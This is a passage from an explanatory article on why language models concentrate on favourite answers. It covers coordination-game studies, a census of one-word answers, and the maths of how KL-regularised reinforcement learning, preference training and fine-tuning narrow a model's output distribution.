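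A favourite can also depend on a small part of the network. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found that Qwen3-4B put 79 percent of its probability among valid answers from 1 to 30 on 17. The larger Qwen3-8B was split between 15 (53 percent) and 17 (47 percent). When the range was 1 to 40, Qwen3-4B gave 17 in only 2 percent of replies. Setting the activation of a single neuron to zero raised that share to 77 percent across 16 new wordings of the request. Huang and Liu had selected the neuron for its effect on 17, so the experiment shows that a small change inside a model can replace its favourite. It doesn't show how training produced the preference, which they say is still unknown.

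### Picking, guessing and coordinating

In a game, an option that stands out can serve as a focal point. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sorts the reasons models give in coordination games into several types. With primary salience, a player gives the first answer that comes to mind. With secondary salience, the player gives the answer most likely to come to the other player's mind. With Schelling salience, the player looks for an option that would be obvious to anyone trying to coordinate, such as the Eiffel Tower for a meeting in Paris. All of these can lead to the same answer, so researchers need to vary the instructions to tell them apart.

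Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, did this with questions that economists had earlier put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had its own 14 questions. One Nottingham question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. There were three versions of the instructions:

- **Pick:** choose any option and earn its points.
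- **Guess:** earn points for guessing what a partner chose.
- **Coordinate:** earn points only if both players choose the same option.

Aharon and colleagues asked each model every question 90 times, using three random orders of the options. In the last two versions, they told the model that its partner was another language model.

They measured agreement with the coordination index, the probability that two players drawn at random from a group made the same choice:

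CI = Σⱼ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of players and nⱼ is the number who chose option j. Suppose ten players answer the question about days, and six choose Saturday night, two Friday lunchtime and two Wednesday evening. The index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1)/(10 × 9) = 34/90, or about 0.38. Multiplying by five, the number of options, gives a normalised index of 1.89. The normalised index averages 1 when everyone chooses at random, and it equals the number of options when everyone chooses the same one.

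The table shows the average normalised index for people, three Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen models with 72 billion. Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers within each model family.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
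| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models score higher in almost every row, but any kind of agreement raises the index. A program that always gave the same answer would get the maximum score under all three instructions, even if it ignored its partner. Under "pick", players have no reason to match anyone, so a high score there indicates little variety.

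The increase from "pick" to "coordinate" is better evidence of skill because it shows how much players change their answers when they need to match. People's score rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. Llama's rose by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both. Most of the models' agreement was already present when they were asked only to pick. They started from a higher score than people, so they had less room to improve, but they were still far from the maximum of 5 for a question with five options.

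Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models. Their main comparison pools seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, so a high score requires different models to give the same answers. The pool scored higher than people under "pick". Under "guess" and "coordinate", it scored about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly lower on the Nottingham ones.

People outperformed the models most clearly when one option had an obvious social meaning. For the question about days, most people who had to guess or coordinate chose Saturday night, while the models were split between two answers. Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever was listed first. Another question offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy as a prize. People who had to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money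 and scored 4.33, compared with 1.46 when they only had to pick an option. The models mostly chose chocolate when coordinating and scored 2.71, slightly below their 2.80 for picking.

Some of the models' choices had a logic that few people would share. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime, whereas people who had to guess mostly chose 2000. The models did have some of the relevant knowledge, since they chose Saturday night almost every time when the prompt placed them in Nottingham with a human partner from the city.

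Aharon and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to label the options by what makes them stand out, such as being unique, extreme or central. On the Nottingham questions, GPT-oss-120B mostly chose central options, while people chose options with a wider range of features. On the Amsterdam questions, the model's choices were spread more evenly. This evidence is weaker than the scores because it comes from one model's answers and depends on another model's labels.

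A focal point helps only if both players recognise it. When Aharon and colleagues mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's, the normalised index in the "coordinate" condition was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

GPT-oss-120B did better with people in the Bargaining Table, where the cue is visible in the layout of the game. Two players on a board each decide who should get each disc, and both lose points on any disc they disagree about. A natural rule is to give each disc to the nearer player. Two people earned 51.5 points between them. When the model took the first seat and was matched with people's recorded choices in the second, the total rose to 60.8. A program that always followed the nearest-player rule raised it to 65.6.

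### A census of favourite words

Different models can have the same favourite answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts that asked for a single word, such as the name of a tree. Each model answered each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95 percent of the tree answers, and hammer made up 95 percent of the tool answers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80 percent of the total. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

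These figures combine how often one model repeats an answer with how often different models agree. To separate the two, Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer in 14 categories and compared the results with people's first answers.

| Measure | 105 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer (%) | 75 | 34 |
| Effective number of answers | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The models and the people had the same top answer in only five of the 14 categories, but 92 percent of the models' favourites were words that at least one person had given. The models therefore mostly choose from the answers people give, but concentrate on far fewer of them. For example, 14 percent of people named orange first when asked for a fruit, but orange made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers (0.4 percent).

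The two procedures differed. The people were American undergraduates who, in about 2004, listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used the first one each person gave. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

Models probably favor the words most strongly associated with the request. Parikh's data do not support the more obvious explanation, that models repeat the most common words. The models' top answer was the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but 92 percent of the models' answers for a vegetable were "carrot". "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have had an average share of 12 percent instead of 63.

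Base models already have many of these associations. Parikh took about six leading answers in each category and checked which one several base models gave the highest probability. That answer was also the most common one among the 105 models in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. This is the best evidence here that text makes some answers more likely even before post-training, although the base models' answers were much more varied. "Serendipity" is an exception. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 attempts, and it became the top answer only after post-training.

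As with GPT-4o's random numbers, there is often a shared second choice. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 percent of the answers were mustard. Asking for something unusual also produced a different most common answer. When an earlier panel of 44 models was asked for an unusual fruit, 44 percent of the answers were durian.

### Does concentration help copies of a model?

Two copies of a model favour the same options, which should help them in games that reward matching and hurt them in games that reward choosing different options. Suppose each copy sees the same prompt and independently chooses option i with probability pᵢ. They match with probability Σ pᵢ². If they each get 1 point for matching and 0 otherwise, this is also their average payoff. If they instead get the point for choosing different options, their average payoff is 1 − Σ pᵢ².

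| Choice probabilities | Payoff for matching | Payoff for differing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| 1/3 each | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The concentrated model earns twice as much as a random one in the first game and half as much in the second.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models against copies of themselves in one-shot games with two to ten actions. They told each model that the other player was running the same model. They also rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first action would not be mistaken for coordination. They scored outcomes on a scale from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 as the payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium.

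The results for the 11 smaller open-weight models mostly fit the calculation. The models generally scored above zero in matching games, and Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B reached 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt and in a game about contributing to a shared benefit. In games that reward players for choosing differently, several models scored below −0.5, including Gemma 3 12B. So the same model can seem good or bad at coordination depending on whether the game rewards agreement.

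The high scores in matching games do not prove that the models relied on focal points. In the stag hunt, the payoffs show the best joint outcome, so two copies could agree just by aiming for it. The answers are also not a baseline, because the models knew they were playing copies of themselves and might have reasoned that a copy would make the same choice.

The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in most of the games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 even when the players had to choose different actions. Neither repeating a favourite nor choosing at random can produce that result, because with two actions, copies that have the same probabilities differ at most half the time. Something must have distinguished the two copies, perhaps their labels as Player 1 and Player 2.

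Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the open-weight models in games between teams of two or three copies. When the games had three actions, nearly all the scores fell below equilibrium. Sharing a favourite is less useful when a team must divide its members among several actions to do well.

### Games the models have read about

A model may also favour an answer because its training data described the game itself. The models that Gao and colleagues tested could usually recite the rules of the two-thirds guessing game but not those of the 11–20 game. Only Claude 3 Sonnet ever recited the 11–20 rules correctly, in about 3 percent of attempts.

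Earlier studies found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the two-thirds game, but most models did not seem to do so in the 11–20 game. Gao and colleagues suggest that the good results in the two-thirds game, which is famous, may come from memory. This is plausible because explanations of that game often include the equilibrium and typical human guesses, so a model trained on them could give a sensible number without working it out.

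Reciting the rules shows that a model has read about a game, but not that it uses what it read when it plays. A stronger test would change the fraction or disguise the game and see whether the answers still made sense. A model that fails to recite the rules may still have learned from a text about the game. The two games also differ in ways other than how well known they are, so memory may not explain the different results.

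The prompt itself may explain why GPT-4 always answers 19. It mentions both 20 and a bonus for asking for one less, which may be enough to make 19 stand out. Memory of the published experiment is unlikely to be the cause.

Gao and colleagues warn that their results could change if a model memorises the game or their paper. Models trained since their tests may have had both the rules and the human results in their training data. If these models give a human-like spread of answers in the 11–20 game, that would therefore be weaker evidence that they can predict how people behave in a game that wasn't in their training data.

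## How training after pretraining concentrates probability

Pretraining text makes some answers more likely than others, but base models spread their answers more widely than instruction-tuned models. Post-training has up to three main stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, such as the solution to a maths problem, and rewards the model for correct ones.

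The best-known method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. During this second step, a small difference in scores can lead a model that used to give a range of answers to give only one.

### Reward with a penalty for change

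A model that learns from reward alone can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Call the starting model's probability for an answer b(y), the new probability π(y) and the reward R(y). The aim of training is to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/b(y))

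The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, which is zero if nothing has changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the starting model has often been through supervised fine-tuning already, but the examples below start from a base model. The best possible distribution is

π*(y) = b(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of b(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

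Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Solving the formula for R(y) and putting the result into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y))

Only the last sum depends on π. It is the divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so π* is the single best solution.

Suppose a base model chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The first action earns 0.2 more reward than the others, and β is 0.05. Multiplying the first action's probability by exp(0.2/0.05), or 54.6, gives it a weight of 21.8, while the others keep weights of 0.30. The first action's new probability is 21.8/22.4, or 97 percent, and the other two have 1.3 percent each. The table shows the result for other values of β.

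| β | Factor for the first action | First action (%) | Each other action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 45 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 64 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 83 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 97 | 1.3 |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 99.99 | 0.003 |

The first action is better by the same small amount in every row. The ratio between any two answers explains why the results differ so much:

ln(π*(1)/π*(2)) = ln(b(1)/b(2)) + (R(1) − R(2))/β

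The reward gap, divided by β, adds to the gap between the two answers' logits. In the example it adds 4. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate the effect for a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. The gap in logits grows by 100, so if the two answers started out equally likely, the one with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

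The penalty does little to prevent this when answers are short. A model that always gives one answer incurs a penalty of β ln(1/b), where b is the answer's starting probability. For the action that started at 0.40, the penalty is 0.05 × 0.92 = 0.046. Dropping the other two actions raises the average reward by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, more than twice the penalty.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that mode collapse comes from the objective rather than a fault in training. Better data, more computing power or a perfect optimiser would not restore variety, because the concentrated distribution has the highest score. They also analyse a reversed penalty, β Σ b(y) ln(b(y)/π(y)), which many researchers expected to protect variety. In the three-action example, it reduces the first action's share from 97 to 87 percent, but with β at 0.001 the share is still 99.7 percent.

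*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It says the penalty "prevents mode collapse" because π* gives every answer some probability if the starting model does. The mathematics is right, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice. The mix of responses depends on how large each probability is, which depends on the reward gap and β.

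The reward also applies to one reply at a time. If a rater likes 42 as a random number, that answer gets the same score on the thousandth request as on the first. Jang and colleagues point out that a model trained on such rewards gets the highest reward by repeating its best answer. They suggest scoring groups of replies instead, so that variety can affect the reward.

### When several answers are equally good

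If two answers earn the same reward, the reward term in their ratio is zero, so the ratio stays the same as in the starting model, however weak the penalty is. With equal rewards for all three actions, the shares remain 40, 30 and 30 percent. If a checker accepts the first two and rejects the third, a very small β brings the shares close to 57, 43 and 0 percent, which keeps the 4 to 3 ratio between the first two.

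GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a problem too, because training never makes a rare answer more likely relative to an equally good common one. However, the imbalance comes from the starting model, and the objective keeps it without making it worse. If tuned models are more concentrated than their base versions on questions with many good answers, either the rewards were not quite equal or training did not reach the ideal solution.

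Dymetman explains that training can fall short of the ideal distribution because a real network cannot represent every distribution, so keeping the right proportions may conflict with avoiding wrong answers. In an example with five answers, three of them correct, one candidate distribution gives correct answers 93 percent of the time and is only 0.07 in total variation distance from the ideal. Another is correct 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on a single answer, and its distance from the ideal is 0.54. When the penalty weight β is below about 0.064, the concentrated candidate scores higher. A weaker penalty, which should bring the model closer to the ideal, can therefore make a limited model collapse onto one answer.

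The path of training can also favour common answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study training for average reward without a penalty. Let pᵢ be the probability of answer i and Aᵢ its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. Under idealised training, the log ratio of two answers changes at the rate

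pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

The update to an answer's probability is proportional to that probability, so a common answer grows faster than an equally good rare one. Suppose the three actions from the earlier example have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the first two earn a reward of 1 while the third earns 0. The average reward is 0.7, so the first two both have an advantage of 0.3. Their updates are 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09, which widens the first action's lead. By the time the third action has fallen to 1 percent, the equation gives the first two about 71 and 28 percent, compared with 57 and 43 percent at the ideal penalised solution.

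Sinha and colleagues write that this happens even when rewards are equal, but in their equation it happens only if at least one answer earns less. If all answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. The drift also slows as the worse answers disappear. A penalty opposes the drift, but they argue it needs careful tuning to prevent collapse.

One experiment trained a program in a grid with four equally good regions. It used Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method that compares each attempt with the average of a batch, and added a bonus for varied behaviour. Most of the probability still ended up in one region. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred led the program to find all four.

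### A preference for familiar text

In many games no answer is clearly best, so a slight preference among raters could determine which one the model learns. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychology research that found people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to believe statements that are easy to process.

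They use an answer's log probability under a base model as a measure of how typical it is. Leaving out a noise term, the reward is then

R(y) = U(y) + α ln b(y)

where U(y) is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Because exp((α/β) ln b(y)) equals b(y) to the power α/β, the best solution becomes

π*(y) ∝ b(y)^γ exp(U(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α raises the base probabilities to a power γ above 1, which favours the answers that were already common. Suppose three actions are equally good and have base probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, γ is 11. The odds of the first action against the second rise from 4/3 to (4/3)¹¹, or about 23.7. The first action's probability rises from 0.40 to about 0.92, and the others fall to about 0.04 each. Without the bias (α = 0), the probabilities would not change.

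The researchers looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then checked whether the more typical reply got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised a reply's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42 to 47 percent. Using all 28,283 pairs and controlling for correctness, the estimates of α were 0.46 and 0.49.

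This is good evidence that typical replies get better ratings, but part of the reason may be that they are clearer, even when the replies compared are equally correct. The regression uses the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. The ratings are for ordinary replies to users, so α could be different for a one-word move in a game. γ also depends on β, which varies between models.

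In a simpler test on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred reply a higher probability in 51.6 to 61.7 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for human-rated summaries, at 51.6 to 56.4 percent. One of the other datasets contains GPT-4's judgements instead of people's. This test did not control for quality, so it is weaker evidence than the matched pairs.

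Typicality bias also cannot explain every favourite. It raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which leaves their order unchanged, so the base model's top answer would stay on top. Yet OLMo 3.1 32B favoured "serendipity" only after post-training. For a rare answer to overtake a common one, its reward has to be higher by β times the difference in their log probabilities. With β at 0.05, an answer that is initially 100 times rarer needs a reward only 0.23 higher (0.05 × 4.6).

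### Learning from examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model, without a reward, to give the example answers a high probability. The best fit gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the examples. If 17, 42 and 73 are equally common answers to requests for a random number in the training data, the best fit gives each a probability of one third. The model learns to say 42 if that is the answer in every example.

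A narrow set of examples can give a model a favourite answer without any preference training. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about a lighthouse and someone named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Training at this stage doesn't always cause collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that a model's output can be less or more varied than the text it should imitate, depending on the model and the data. Fine-tuning on suitable examples can reduce the mismatch in both cases.

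### Models before and after post-training

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions. They gave each model a target distribution and asked for one draw from it, repeating the request 200 times at temperature 1. The five targets were a uniform choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70:30 choice between two options, and two uneven distributions over five options. They measured the total variation distance between the model's draws and each target, and counted a distance above 0.20 as a failure.

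| Model | Average error, base | Average error, tuned | Failures, base | Failures, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Tuned Qwen gave practically the same answer to a question every time, even though the prompt told it what the proportions should be. Its errors on the five targets were 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.50, exactly what a model would get by always giving the most likely option.

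The base models also sampled poorly. Their average errors were around 0.20, while a perfect sampler would average about 0.04 in 200 draws. All three failed both uneven five-option targets, with errors of at least 0.30. Post-training also improved one result, reducing Llama's error on the 70:30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02. A second run with new random numbers gave the same ordering of the averages.

Mistral's developers say they made its tuned version with supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF. Its error still more than doubled, so this kind of collapse can occur without training on human feedback.

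The OLMo 2 family, whose developers released a model from every stage, shows how the error builds up.

| OLMo 2 7B | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimization | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.442 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a form of preference training that adjusts the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. It added about as much error as supervised fine-tuning did, and the last stage added less. These differences show where the error grew in this sequence, but each stage started from the result of the one before, so the same stage might have a different effect on its own.

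The collapse depended more on the kind of training than on the amount. To check whether more training of any kind would cause it, Jang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder. Its developers continued pretraining the Qwen 2.5 base model on trillions more tokens, without instruction data. Qwen2.5-Coder's average error was 0.168, slightly below the original base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.540.

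A weakness of these comparisons is that the base models saw three solved examples before each request, while the tuned models got a chat prompt with no examples. To remove this difference, Jang and colleagues gave every model the base-style prompt and changed only the weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplied the difference by a factor s and added the result to the base model's weights. This gives the base model at s = 0 and the tuned model at s = 1, while s = 1.25 moves the weights a quarter further in the same direction. They also recorded the average probability of the most likely answer.

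| s | OLMo 2 error | OLMo 2 top answer | Qwen 2.5 error | Qwen 2.5 top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.404 | 0.248 | 0.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.456 | 0.379 | 0.702 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

The OLMo columns cover only supervised fine-tuning. At s = 1, OLMo's error was almost the same with the base-style prompt (0.317) as with the chat prompt (0.321). For Qwen, the base-style prompt lowered the error from 0.540 to 0.459, so the prompt accounts for about a quarter of the original gap between Qwen's base and tuned versions, and the weights account for the rest. This is the study's strongest evidence that post-training itself concentrates the answers, because nothing else changed along each column.

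The models in the matched pairs all had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, since comparable pairs of larger models are harder to find. The prompts also supplied the targets, whereas a baseline prompt for a game has none. However, the tuned models in the study could still describe the proportions accurately when asked, so they had not simply lost that information.

### Random numbers and mixed-strategy games

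In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared base and tuned models in games. They tested the Llama 3.1 base model at two sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, against four tuned versions. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct, and the other three used an open recipe called Tulu 3. Of those three, one was trained with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO, and one with the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

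They first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, which Llama-Instruct gave most of the time. By a chi-squared measure, the tuned models were at least about ten times as far from an even distribution as the base models. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training probably strengthened a preference learned from text. The 70-billion-parameter models were further from an even distribution than the 8-billion-parameter ones, and this was also true among the base models.

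In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could read the model's probabilities and always played the move that beats the model's most likely one. They also ran a hide-and-seek game in which the model picked one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one.

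In both games, the model loses a round when it makes its most likely choice, so the percentage of lost rounds is an estimate of its average modal share.

| Rounds lost (%) | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even random choice | 33.3 | 33.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Base | 47.9 | 49.4 | 33.1 | 24.5 |
| Tulu, supervised | 51.4 | 47.7 | 59.1 | 46.9 |
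| Tulu, DPO | 58.1 | 55.2 | 75.0 | 65.1 |
| Tulu, full | 61.4 | 55.9 | 77.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama-Instruct | 57.8 | 67.1 | 56.5 | 69.0 |

The difference is largest in hide-and-seek. The larger base model chose its most likely hiding place in about a quarter of rounds, while Llama-Instruct chose its own in more than two thirds. The base models had the best score, measured as wins minus losses, in all four comparisons. The supervised version came close in rock-paper-scissors, and at 70 billion parameters it lost slightly fewer rounds than the base model but also won fewer.

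The base models also fell short of the ideal here. In rock-paper-scissors, they put about half their probability on one move, when putting a third on each move would have been safe.

The prompt included the earlier rounds, so these results are not one-shot baselines. The tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which the base models did not consistently do. Part of the concentration may therefore be a reaction to the previous result. Counting only first rounds would measure the models' choices without this effect.

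### The dispute over human feedback

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, began the argument about which kind of training causes mode collapse. It compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the tuned text-davinci-002. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept writing that there was no one answer, often with more than 99 percent probability on each token.

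Changing the prompt could restore some variety. When the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002's numbers were even more evenly spread than davinci's. The collapse was therefore strongest in prompts that looked like questions or instructions, the formats that post-training uses.

The essay originally blamed RLHF. Its author then learned that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, without RLHF, and added a correction at the top. The observations still stood, but they now suggested that this fine-tuning was the cause.

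In 2023, another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which had been trained with RLHF, and found that it did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models. The post also argued that the penalty in RLHF should keep a model's entropy near its starting value, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

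The experiment provided a useful counterexample, but it was small, and two of its prompts imitated a computer session, a format in which text-davinci-002 was already known to give varied numbers. The theoretical argument is also weaker for short answers than it sounds. In the three-action example, putting all the probability on the first action diverges from the base model by only 0.92 nats, so a penalty that permits that much divergence would not prevent the collapse.

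Readers also objected that the entropy of single tokens can miss repetition, because a model can word its sentences in many ways and still end every story the same way. One commenter found it much harder to get text-davinci-003 than text-davinci-002 to change the kind of poetry it wrote. The post later acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed lower-entropy answers after RLHF, and kept only the narrower claim that there was no strong reason to expect RLHF to cause more collapse than other fine-tuning.

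Later evidence supports part of each position. Supervised fine-tuning can concentrate answers without any human-feedback stage, as the 2023 post suggested and as tuned Mistral and the first stage of OLMo 2 show. But OLMo 2's error kept rising during preference training and reinforcement learning. At both model sizes in West and Potts's games, the Tulu version with only supervised fine-tuning lost fewer rounds than the versions with further training. The original suspicion about preference and reward training was therefore reasonable, even though the model that prompted it was a poor example.

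Findings differ on the effects of supervised fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, whereas Jang and colleagues found that both increased error by similar amounts. The difference may come from the training data or from what the researchers measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured the variety of next-token predictions separately from the variety of complete outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based training affected the two differently. These two kinds of variety are the same when a model immediately gives a one-token answer, but they can differ when it writes out its reasoning first.

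## Reasoning that ends in a single action

Reasoning before answering often makes a model's answer more predictable, even though the model makes hundreds of random draws on the way to its answer rather than the one or few it would make if it answered immediately.

### How lines of reasoning add up

Many different texts can make the same argument, so we can group them into lines of reasoning. For an action a, the average over texts given earlier then becomes an average over lines of reasoning r:

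P(a) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(a | r)

After a long argument r for one action, the probability of any action a, P(a | r), is usually close to 0 or 1. So the overall probability of an action is roughly the total probability of all the lines of reasoning that end in it.

Suppose a model can follow three lines of reasoning about a choice between Top and Bottom. The first two end in Top with probability 0.99, and the third ends in Top with probability 0.01. If the model follows them with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the probability of Top is 0.594 + 0.3465 + 0.0005, or about 0.94. The first two lines may involve different reasons, but they add no variety to the model's choices because they reach the same conclusion. If the model instead follows the three lines with probabilities 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, the probability of Top falls to about 0.60, even though each line is as likely to end in Top as before.

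With two actions, a standard result about variance separates the two sources of spread. Let p be the overall chance of Top and pᵣ its chance after line r:

p(1 − p) = Σᵣ P(r) pᵣ(1 − pᵣ) + Σᵣ P(r)(pᵣ − p)²

The first sum is the uncertainty left at the end of each line, and the second is the disagreement between lines. The first sum is 0.01 in both versions of the example, while the second is 0.05 when most lines favour Top and 0.23 when the lines disagree. When reasoning is decisive, nearly all the remaining variety must come from lines that reach different conclusions.

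### Matching pennies with one large prize

Foster studied this with a version of matching pennies in which one prize varies. In each cell, the first amount goes to the player called Row and the second to the player called Column.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

Row does better when the two choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does better when they don't. The base prize u was a hypothetical $10, $100 or $1,000, and the multiplier k was 2, 4 or 8. A higher k raises only Row's prize for Top and Left.

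There is no equilibrium in pure strategies, so each player has to make the other willing to randomize. Let p be the chance that Row plays Top. Column then earns, on average,

- pu + (1 − p)2u = (2 − p)u from Left
- p2u + (1 − p)u = (1 + p)u from Right

These are equal only if p = ½. Column's prizes don't depend on k, so Row should play Top half the time even when the prize for it is enormous.

Now let q be the chance that Column plays Left. Row earns

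- qku + (1 − q)u from Top
- qu + (1 − q)2u from Bottom

Row's two actions have equal expected payoffs when kq + 1 − q = 2 − q, so q = 1/k. Column should play Left 50 percent of the time at k = 2, 25 percent at k = 4 and 12.5 percent at k = 8. A larger prize for Row changes Column's equilibrium strategy but not Row's.

People do not play this way. The game comes from *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001), in which 50 economics students played it once for real money, 25 in each role. When Row's prize for Top and Left was 80 cents, equivalent to k = 2, 48 percent of the Row players chose Top. That share rose to 96 percent when the prize was $3.20 (k = 8) and fell to 8 percent when it was 44 cents. The equilibrium is 50 percent in all three cases, and Goeree and Holt concluded that it predicts Row's behaviour only by coincidence, when the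 payoffs are symmetric. They also cite experiments in which Row players still favoured Top after as many as 50 rounds, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the result.

### What six models chose

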